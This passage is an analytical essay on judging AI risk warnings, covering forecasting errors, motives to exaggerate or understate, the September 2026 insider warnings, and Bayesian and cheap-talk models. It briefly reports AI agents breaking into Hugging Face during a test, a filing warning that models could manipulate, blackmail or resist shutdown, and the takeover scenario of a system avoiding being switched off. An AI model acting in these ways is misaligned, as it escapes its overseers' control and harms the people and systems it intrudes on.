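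Past cases are a better guide when whatever drove them is still at work. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, acknowledges that political experts have predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation. But it notes that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular, even though nobody can predict the individual breakthroughs. That is a reason to take trends in AI capability seriously. There is no similar trend for catastrophes caused by AI, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the numbers people give for them.

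### Judging by resemblance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggests in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* that people judge strange forecasts by resemblance. The less an event looks like what usually results from a situation, the less probable it seems. Thinking machines therefore seem improbable in the same way as water flowing uphill or an egg unscrambling itself. Few people work through comparison classes when they hear such a forecast.

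Rejecting claims that sound absurd is usually a good rule. A claim that an object will fall upward, for example, is almost always false. The rule fails for helium balloons, and someone who can calculate the lift should trust the calculation over the impression. It also fails over long periods, because what counts as normal changes. Yudkowsky notes that much of the twentieth century would have seemed absurd to people in the nineteenth, although none of it violated conservation of energy. A forecast that contradicts well-tested physics deserves a much larger discount than one that merely sounds odd.

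Nobody has time to investigate every odd claim, so people dismiss some without looking into them. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of someone who hears about evolution and refuses to think further because it seems obvious to them that monkeys can't turn into humans. That person is making a mistake, but it is hard to say what the mistake is, because the same quick dismissal works well on most nonsense.

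Warnings about AI also resemble fiction. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress that people in policy discussions often treat talk of AGI as a science-fiction pipe dream or "a marketing ploy" (quoted in Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). But an event's appearance in fiction is weak evidence that it won't happen, since novelists also write about wars and epidemics. One of Kott and Perconti's five sources was *The War in 2020*, an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer, and they describe some of its technology as uncannily accurate.

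Yudkowsky also suspects that absurd claims bother people more when the person making them wants something. A stranger who claims to have seen a little blue man is odd, but if he wants your wallet so that the little blue man can bring you gold, he is probably a thief. If this is right, people will resist a warning more than a forecast of the same event, because a warning comes with a request. Yudkowsky offers no experiment to support the idea.

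In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees agreed, and dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. But one unnamed ranking member (a committee's senior minority-party member) thought Coxon was wrong, and said that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Axios).

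This doubt is partly reasonable, because someone who confidently makes a very improbable claim is more likely than most people to be careless or dishonest. But an official can easily count the same doubt twice. Suppose a speaker puts the probability of a disaster at 10%. The official finds that implausible and lowers it fivefold, to 2%. The official then decides that anyone who would say this is unreliable, and lowers it fivefold again, to 0.4%. The second reduction puts the forecast below the 1% threshold in the earlier example, although the official has learned nothing new about the speaker. The lawmaker in Solender's report still supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save their own staff the time of learning about the subject.

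### Underestimating growth

People also find rapid growth hard to picture. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue, by intuition, a series of numbers or a graph that grew by a constant factor. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. The errors were larger for faster growth, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growth improved the answers.

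Suppose an AI system can do 0.1% of the tasks in some profession, and that share doubles every year. After four years it can do 1.6%, and an official who checks will reasonably conclude that it is useless for almost everything. The share has risen by an average of less than 0.4 percentage points a year, so a straight-line projection gives about 3.5% in year nine. If the doubling continues, the share will be 51% by then, and the system will be able to do every task before the end of year ten. Most of the change comes in the last two years, which leaves little time to pass a law.

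*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies of the same error, conducted with Americans in late March 2020. In one, participants described the growth in cases as closer to a straight line than it was, and conservatives did so more than liberals. In the other two, instructions to avoid this mistake raised people's estimates of the growth, which in turn increased their support for social distancing. This is more encouraging than Wagenaar and Sagaria's result, but the epidemic was already in the news every day, and officials get no such reminder of a technology twenty years away.

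The opposite mistake is to assume that growth will continue. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling rate of coal extraction, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Most growth eventually slows and follows an S-curve, which looks almost exactly like an exponential until it starts to bend. Fisher and Severini describe a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects technology as a whole to keep accelerating, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. But the location of the bend is hard to predict. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

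### Specialists make the same mistakes

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had a good reason, since the experiments of the time used far more energy to bombard atoms than they released, but it applied only to methods physicists already knew. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of a chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction sets off more. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in 1938, and a reactor was running in Chicago by the end of 1942, so an official who trusted the world's leading nuclear physicist would have been badly wrong within ten years.

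The best recent test of specialists and skilled generalists is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the 3% and 0.38% medians for extinction by AI. Some of its 169 participants were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters" who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on political events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants' short-term forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025.

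| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

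Both groups expected less progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. General progress in AI would improve all four results at once, so they are not independent surprises. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar exercise, run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low.

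Expecting more change does not always make forecasts more accurate. In the same 2022 tournament, both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon capture. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The sceptical official's instinct is therefore generally good, but following it would have led to the wrong answer on all four AI questions.

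Forecasters have since raised their expectations, but AI has sometimes still advanced faster than they expected. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

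The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which is about four doublings in 13 months. An official who had read the first result would have had good reason to think AI was nowhere near doing such work. But the score can double only once more before it approaches 100%, so its growth must soon slow, whatever happens to AI in general.

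### From capable AI to catastrophe

Someone who predicted both rapid progress and catastrophe has so far been right only about the progress. A catastrophe also requires that people lose control of capable systems or misuse them, that the harm is enormous, and that nobody stops it in time. Wise found that people predicted the effects of technologies significantly less accurately than they predicted the technologies themselves.

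The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports how likely LEAP's experts think an AI catastrophe is under slow and rapid progress. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid, with AI able to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. An official who accepts these numbers, and who sees a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress, would put the overall risk at 4%. If progress turns out to be rapid, the risk rises to 10%, which still leaves a 90% chance that the catastrophe will not happen by 2100. The experts consider smaller disasters much more likely, with a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people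 or do $100 billion of damage.

Being right about progress also doesn't show who is right about the danger. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurately people answered short-term questions and how worried they were about long-term risks.

El Louadi's argument from the absence of an intelligence explosion has a related weakness. The absence of an event is evidence against a theory only if the theory predicts that it should have happened by now. Good's explosion begins once a machine is better than human engineers at designing machines, so the decades in which no machine came close are very weak evidence against it. El Louadi replies that AI has improved smoothly as developers have added computing power, with no sign of a sudden acceleration. That is better evidence, particularly against an abrupt explosion. But El Louadi also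 described the models of November 2025 as narrow, and a year of smooth improvement made that description out of date.

Some people who expect transformative AI call it inevitable. Fisher and Severini, who work in a university department of government, compare these claims with earlier theories of history. They argue that the belief rests on three assumptions that technical knowledge cannot settle: that a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the long-run pattern of history will hold, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Someone who is 80% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51% sure of all three. Fisher and Severini also cite evidence that research is getting harder. By one estimate, its productivity halves every 13 years.

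They probably overstate how much of the disagreement is philosophical. People can test whether AI can do a freelancer's job without first agreeing on what intelligence is, and such tests have already changed some experts' minds. But their objection to the claim that AGI is inevitable is strong. Companies and governments that believe AGI will come whatever they do have a reason to race to build it first, so the belief can help bring AGI about. The belief is also hard to reconcile with a warning, which assumes that action can make a difference. When the same speaker tells an official that AGI is unstoppable and that the government must slow it down, the official can reasonably ask which the speaker believes.

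## What exaggeration is, and whether a motive to exaggerate refutes a warning

Officials who suspect that a speaker doesn't fully believe their own warning usually accuse the speaker of exaggerating. Exaggerating a risk means describing it as greater, nearer or more certain than the speaker believes it is. A sincere forecast that turns out far too high is therefore not an exaggeration, but an inflated one is, even if it turns out to be right by luck.

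### Other ways to end up with an inflated risk

An engineer who thinks a dam has a 2% chance of failing this year is exaggerating if they tell the minister it is 10%. An engineer who used the wrong rainfall data might also report 10%, but as an honest mistake, and the minister couldn't tell the difference from the number alone.

Sincere errors can also lean in one direction. Garfinkel (2022) suggests in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that people who first hear of a speculative danger might reasonably give it a 10% chance of ending very badly. If they could get a much clearer view of it, there would be about a 90% chance that they would worry less. Some dangers never become clear, so people stay worried about them. A list of the gravest risks will therefore tend to fill up with those that are hardest to study, even if everyone who contributes to it is honest. This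 is not a reason to ignore them, since 10% may still be the best available estimate.

The engineer might also describe the worst case, in which the dam bursts at night with the reservoir full. Emergency planners need to know about it, and the description is accurate as long as the engineer calls it the worst case and says how likely it is. It becomes misleading when someone repeats it without the probability.

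Selective emphasis is closer to exaggeration. If the engineer mentions the cracks in the dam but leaves out last year's repairs, every sentence is true, but the minister ends up with a higher estimate of the risk than the engineer's own. An engineer who does this on purpose deserves much the same distrust as one who invents a number.

Self-selection can mislead officials even when every expert is honest and leaves nothing out. Imagine 1,000 engineers, of whom 100 think that old dams are very dangerous. Half of those 100 go to work on dam safety, as do 18 (2%) of the other 900. Of the 68 dam safety specialists, 50 (74%) then think old dams are very dangerous, compared with 10% of all engineers. A minister who consults only the specialists will hear an alarming consensus. They may have learned something that other engineers don't know, but some of their agreement existed before they began studying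 dams.

An accusation of dishonesty does not correct most of these problems. The minister would do better to have someone else check the rainfall data, or to ask how likely the worst case is and what engineers in other fields think.

### Who gains from overstating a risk

An interested warner is a person or organization that benefits if others believe the warning. Campaigners can gain donations, members and press coverage from an alarming claim, politicians can gain votes, and researchers can gain grants and attention. Government agencies can gain staff, money and powers. Companies can sell protection against the danger or obtain rules that keep out competitors.

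The American "missile gap" is a well-known case in which estimates of a danger matched the interests of the people making them. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. In August of that year, the intelligence agencies forecast how many of these missiles the Soviet Union would have in place by the middle of 1961. The Air Force, which ran the bombers and long-range missiles that would be used to counter the threat, expected 200. The CIA expected 150, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, expected 50. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25, and historians now generally put the number at four.

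The order of the estimates is suspicious, but it does not show that anyone exaggerated. Soviet leaders were boasting about their missile production, and American analysts had photographs of only a small part of the country. Air Force officers who spent their careers preparing for a Soviet attack may well have believed their own figure, since interests can affect what people believe as well as what they say. Policymakers who ignored the Air Force would still have overestimated the Soviet force, because even the Army and Navy expected at least twice as many missiles as the agencies later found.

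### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

The best-known description of the temptation to overstate comes from a 1989 Discover magazine interview with the climate scientist Stephen Schneider. He said that scientists must tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But he said they are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, which requires public support and media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, along with simplified statements that barely mention any doubts. Schneider called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could resolve. He said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

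Critics have often quoted Schneider's words about scary scenarios without the rest of his statement. An editorial in the Detroit News left out the promise to tell the whole truth, according to ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009). The economist Julian Simon went further, claiming Schneider thought scientists should consider "stretching the truth". In 1996 Schneider complained in APS News, the newsletter of the American Physical Society, that Simon was using part of the quotation seriously out of context. Schneider had been criticising soundbite journalism, which leaves too little time to explain all the caveats or all the plausible threats.

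The full quotation has not satisfied everyone. *We Shouldn't Have to Choose Between Effectiveness & Honesty*, a reader's letter in APS News, agreed that Simon had misquoted Schneider but said the misquotation only crudely overstated what Schneider thought. When Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) printed the longer version, the first commenter saw no substantial difference between it and the shorter one.

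The critics are partly right, though they usually claim too much. Schneider did not recommend stating a risk as greater than one believes it to be. But leaving out doubts is selective emphasis, and viewers of a short television interview cannot tell how much a scientist has left out. This gives them good reason to trust the interview less than a technical report that sets out its uncertainties, but not to think that the report exaggerates too.

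### Reasons to understate a risk or keep quiet

Experts also have reasons not to warn. In *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), ten studies with 5,342 participants found that people are reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks. They expect others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting money if nothing happens.

In one of the studies, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend a $10 billion vaccine programme that would prevent all the harm. Participants rated how likely they would be to give the warning on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.56 among those who would have to warn publicly and 5.25 among those who could warn anonymously. The reluctance to warn publicly is understandable, because if the 5% estimate is correct, the virus will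 not emerge 19 times out of 20, and the expert will look wrong.

Another study compared a storm that had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people with one that had a 99% chance of killing a million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same, but participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when they warned about the unlikely storm. The study found the same pattern among 498 elected local officials in the United States when they imagined warning about a loss of public revenue. When asked about risks from advanced AI, 500 AI researchers were also more worried about criticism for raising an unlikely catastrophe than for raising a likely but smaller harm. This fear seems realistic, since even judges and lawyers considered a warning less justified if the harm had not occurred.

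These situations were imagined, and the average answer in the virus study was above the midpoint of the scale even for public warnings. So fear of blame probably silences some experts but not most, though it may still change which warnings officials hear. An expert who sees a 2% chance of disaster will probably look foolish for speaking up, and has a lot to lose. A colleague who sees an 80% chance expects to be proved right, and someone who profits from the alarm has a reason to risk their reputation. If the moderately worried keep quiet, officials will think that only zealots and people who stand to profit believe in the danger.

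Worried people may also keep quiet to protect a cause. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people who see real risks from AI are probably afraid that a false alarm would make the movement less credible when the next danger comes. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the fear of one interviewee in Nathan and Hyams's study of looking like a "doomsday prepper".

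Experts who do speak can also understate a risk. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that climate scientists have tended to do this. Sceptics had long accused these scientists of exaggerating to win funding and attention, so Brysse and colleagues gathered studies that compared past projections with what had happened. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models had projected. The panel's projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

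Some errors went the other way. The IPCC's first report projected more warming than occurred, and its median sea-level projection was also too high. The panel's later temperature projections were about right, but it was slightly more definite about hurricanes than a later review by ten specialists with a wide range of views.

Brysse and colleagues attribute the low projections to the culture of science. Scientists value restraint and objectivity, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. They may also fear the kind of attack that Schneider suffered. Brysse and colleagues call the result "erring on the side of least drama".

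This is strong evidence against the claim that climate scientists systematically exaggerated in their formal assessments. The evidence that they deliberately held back is weaker. Scientists may believe a projection that is too low or too high, so the error alone doesn't prove understatement or exaggeration. Ice sheet models were poor in 2001, and poor models can produce low figures even if professional norms have no effect. Some of the studies used overlapping data, and Brysse and colleagues accept that the cases are few and that other explanations are possible. A New York Times opinion piece made the broader claim that scientists got climate change badly wrong by underestimating it. Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, disputed this for Science Feedback, saying that scientists' projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

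Companies also have reasons to understate risks, since a firm that calls its own product dangerous may lose customers and invite lawsuits and regulation. In most industries people usually worry about understatement, so it is odd that AI companies are so often accused of exaggerating.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon had spent about three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic when he wrote on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic because the companies were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, wrote that people inside and outside the industry had already raised this complaint. Coxon added that his post was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives often softened their language in the press to sound sensible while expressing fear in private. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his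 shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that he did not accuse Anthropic of cutting corners on safety at the time. He feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company to take greater risks.

Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for getting superintelligent systems (ones far more capable than people) to do what their makers intend. Another employee, Samuel Marks, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to The Nightly's *Anthropic researchers warn AI could ‘kill all humans’ within a decade*.

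Members of Congress responded quickly. Policymakers in Washington were already uneasy because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu pressed for a law requiring a human-operated "kill switch". House leaders were less moved. Solender noted that the House had four more days in session before the November elections, and that the only related bill its Speaker had scheduled concerned data centres.

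Two weeks later, several Republican senators told Raw Story (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026) that the warnings served the companies' interests. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, saw "rent-seeking by giant companies", which means using government rules to obtain profits that a firm could not win in open competition. Rick Scott recalled that when he was governor of Florida, firms that asked for regulation wanted to get rid of their rivals. Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they could sell later. Fortune (2026) had already reported in August that the investor David Sacks had repeatedly called Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

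Cruz mainly objected to the remedy. Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that he was working on an AI safety bill that same month with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. A senator can consistently believe that AI is dangerous and suspect that the largest companies want rules written to suit themselves.

Other critics saw the warnings as advertising. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), called them "criti-hype", a term coined by the scholar Lee Vinsel for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. On this view, the warnings imply that a technology able to destroy humanity must be important enough to deserve enormous investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling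 shares to the public, and that an AI able to wipe out civilisation could presumably also do routine office work such as answering emails. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested almost the opposite motive. They argued that the companies were spending money so fast that they might really want a slowdown for financial reasons rather than for safety.

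Seymour accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were speaking in good faith, and Serazio thought the warnings worked as a sales pitch whether or not anyone intended it. Both were criticizing the effect of the warnings, not accusing Coxon and Hubinger of exaggeration in the sense used here. A sincere warning can help sell a product and still be true. If a drug company truthfully reports that its painkiller is strong enough to cause fatal overdoses, some customers may conclude that it works.

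Seymour also made an argument about the danger itself, which does not depend on anyone's motives. In the usual story of AI catastrophe, a system acquires an unintended goal and then pursues further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Seymour replied that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that researchers describe its regular behaviour as a goal and then treat the description as a cause. This is a fair warning about loose language, but a faulty thermostat can still start a fire, and a system that reliably acts to prevent its own shutdown would be dangerous whatever we call the cause. The dispute is about whether AI systems will behave in this way and how well people could stop them, and asking who benefits cannot answer either question.

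### Alexander's reply

In October, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the stories about corporate motives were clearly false. He gave three reasons: experts with no ties to AI companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and a plot of this kind would be very foolish.

As evidence from independent experts, Alexander cited a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and the careers of several prominent people. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for their work on deep learning, also began campaigning. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and is not worried. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused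 to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

These examples are good evidence against the charge of rent-seeking, because Bengio would gain nothing from rules that protect Anthropic. They are weaker evidence against the wider suspicion, because people outside the companies can also gain grants, donations and public attention from a warning. Self-selection matters too, since people who become campaigners are more worried than those who don't. And Alexander shows that many independent experts are worried, but not that they are *as* worried as people in the industry, which would require asking both groups the same question.

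Alexander's evidence about the leaders concerns Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In October 2013, before OpenAI and Anthropic existed and when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long recorded discussion with Yudkowsky and others about the danger of superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said publicly that he hoped competing organisations could cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the question of how to raise more money.

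This rules out the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell shares in 2026, because he already believed in it thirteen years earlier. He may still state the belief more strongly now than he did then, since a person can hold a view sincerely for years and put it more forcefully once that becomes profitable. The worry also came before the companies and was useful to them from the start. Seymour notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to Google's DeepMind.

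The argument from foolishness is the hardest to test. A company that frightens people about its own product may get much harsher rules than it wanted, and Sanders's proposed ban would have been a disaster for Anthropic's business. But companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and asking for regulation need not be foolish if the rules keep out competitors, which is what Scott thought the firms in Florida wanted. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, made the more modest claim that Amodei has so much money at stake that "a modicum of skepticism" about his motives is only fair. Alexander's objection does not answer that claim, because it addresses only a deliberate plot.

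Events since then are consistent with both views. In October, Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that future models could become manipulative or try to preserve themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* (2026). Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reported that the company raised $81.3 billion in the November sale and that its share price rose 17% on the first day. The warning did not scare investors away, but that doesn't show it attracted them. The filing is also weak evidence of what Anthropic believes, because securities law requires companies to tell buyers about risks.

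### A middle position

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, believed the insiders were sincere but did not accept their conclusion. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks, including false claims about how long he had worked at the companies. Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues thought, and Hubinger's reply supported the report. But Marcus saw less reason to think that people in these companies understood war, politics or anything else outside their technical field. He had never seen any of them explain convincingly how a superintelligent machine would kill everyone.

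The most useful point in the debate is the distinction between what insiders believe and whether they are right. Coxon is a witness to what insiders believe, but only one expert among many on whether they are right. Philip Ball goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), where he argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI and that most of their predictions have been wrong. The 2022 tournament is evidence against this for AI progress, since the AI experts came closer than the superforecasters on all four measures, but nobody has a track record on catastrophe to check.

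Marcus's objection about extinction is reasonable, but it covers less than his post's title suggests. Hubinger gave extinction a chance of more than 10%, so he presumably thought humanity would more likely than not survive the decade. A reader can therefore agree with Marcus that AI is not going to kill everyone by 2030 without disagreeing with Hubinger. An AI disaster could also be terrible without killing everyone.

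Marcus also claimed that a decade of talk about extinction had made the AI companies richer and more powerful, with investors putting in billions more after each alarm. Investment did follow the warnings, but AI systems were also improving quickly over the same period, which gave investors a more ordinary reason to buy. To measure the warnings' effect, we would need to know how much investors would have spent on equally capable systems that nobody had called dangerous. Even if Marcus is right about the money, that would give worried people a reason to choose their words differently, but it wouldn't change the size of the risk.

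### How much a motive weakens a warning

Someone with a motive to exaggerate might warn officials of a danger even if it weren't real, so the warning is weaker evidence of the danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much weaker.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a risk is grave. An interested warner would speak with probability 0.9 if the risk is grave and 0.6 if it is not. In 1,000 such situations, the risk is grave in 50, and the warner speaks in 45 of them. It is not grave in the other 950, and the warner speaks in 570 of those. Of the 615 warnings, 45 are about a grave risk, so the probability after hearing one is

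(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.615 ≈ 7.3%.

Suppose a different expert has nothing to gain and would give a warning with probability 0.9 if the risk is grave but only 0.1 if it is not. There would be 45 true warnings and 95 false ones, and the probability that the risk is grave, given a warning, would rise to 32%.

The difference lies in the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, for the interested warner and 9 for the disinterested one. A motive to exaggerate pushes the ratio towards 1. At 1, the warning carries no information and the probability of the danger stays at 5%. The motive would refute the warning, in the sense of making the danger less probable than 5%, only if it pushed the ratio below 1.

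| Warner | Speaks if the risk is grave | Speaks if it is not | Probability after a warning | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 32% | 0.6% |
| Gains from being believed | 0.9 | 0.6 | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| Warns whatever the facts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5% | 5% |
| Fears blame for a false alarm | 0.3 | 0.02 | 44% | 3.6% |
| Would hide a real danger | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.6% | 8.4% |

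People who fear blame, like the participants in Caviola and colleagues' studies, seldom give warnings, but the warnings they do give are very informative. Their silence offers little reassurance, because they would probably have kept quiet about a real danger too. An official who takes the absence of warnings from cautious scientists as a sign of safety makes at least as large a mistake as an official who believes every campaigner.

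A warning is evidence against a danger only if the person giving it would have hidden a real one. People who say that nobody would build something they truly thought could kill everyone rely on this kind of reasoning. Rick Scott said roughly this to Raw Story, saying that people with families shouldn't be building something that would kill them. The argument works only if sincere believers would stop building or keep quiet. Many of them say that if careful people don't build the technology, reckless people will. That may be a bad justification, but people who accept it will both warn and build, so continuing to build is weak evidence that they are lying.

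Whether a weakened warning matters depends on how likely the harm must be to justify a precaution. If that threshold is 6%, the interested warner's 7.3% is enough. If it is 10%, the official should wait for better evidence. If it is 1%, the precaution was already worthwhile at 5%, so the official does not need to decide whether to trust the warner.

The numbers for the self-interested warner can also apply to an honest one. Suppose 90% of the researchers at a company like Anthropic would believe in a grave risk if it existed, and 60% would believe in it if it did not, because worried people apply to work there. One researcher's sincere warning would then raise the official's estimate from 5% to 7.3%, exactly as a self-interested warning would. Further warnings from colleagues would add less than they seem to, because the same hiring process selected them all. A researcher there who looked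 into the danger and was not worried would be more informative. This would happen 10% of the time if the risk were grave and 40% if it were not, so it would lower the estimate from 5% to 1.3%.

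## How expected exaggeration weakens honest warnings

Officials who expect exaggeration will discount every warning, including the honest ones. Experts who know this have a reason to overstate the risk just to get the right response, which gives officials a reason to discount warnings further. In the earlier example, the interested warner spoke with a fixed probability, but in practice each side adjusts to the other, and both can end up worse off.

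Economists study this problem with models of cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no direct penalty for the sender and that the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that an expert whose interests differ from the listener's will reveal only a rough range for the truth. The expert reveals more when the two sides' interests are closer.

### Two believable messages

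Suppose the severity of a risk is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. An expert knows the severity. A policymaker doesn't, and must choose how strongly to respond, also from 0 to 1. The policymaker wants the response to equal the severity, while the expert wants it to be stronger by an amount *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual response and the one it wanted, and both sides know *b*.

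The gap *b* can exist even if the expert is not greedy. An expert who cares about people living twenty years from now will want more done than a minister who thinks mainly of the next election. In the model, this motive has the same effect as wanting a grant.

Suppose an expert wants the policymaker to respond as if a risk were 0.1 higher than the expert thinks it is. If the policymaker believed every number, an expert who saw a risk of 0.35 would say 0.45 and get the response they wanted. The policymaker would learn to subtract 0.1, so the expert would say 0.55, and so on. No fixed correction works, because the expert can always add another 0.1 without penalty.

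Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose the expert says only "low" or "high", with the boundary at *t*. A policymaker who hears "low" knows that the risk is between 0 and *t*, and responds with the average, *t*/2. After "high", the response is (1 + *t*)/2. An expert who sees a risk of exactly *t* must find the two responses equally good, or experts just to one side of the boundary would use the wrong word. This expert wants a response of *t* + *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between the two:

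*t* + *b* = ½[*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = *t*/2 + ¼, which gives *t* = ½ − 2*b*.

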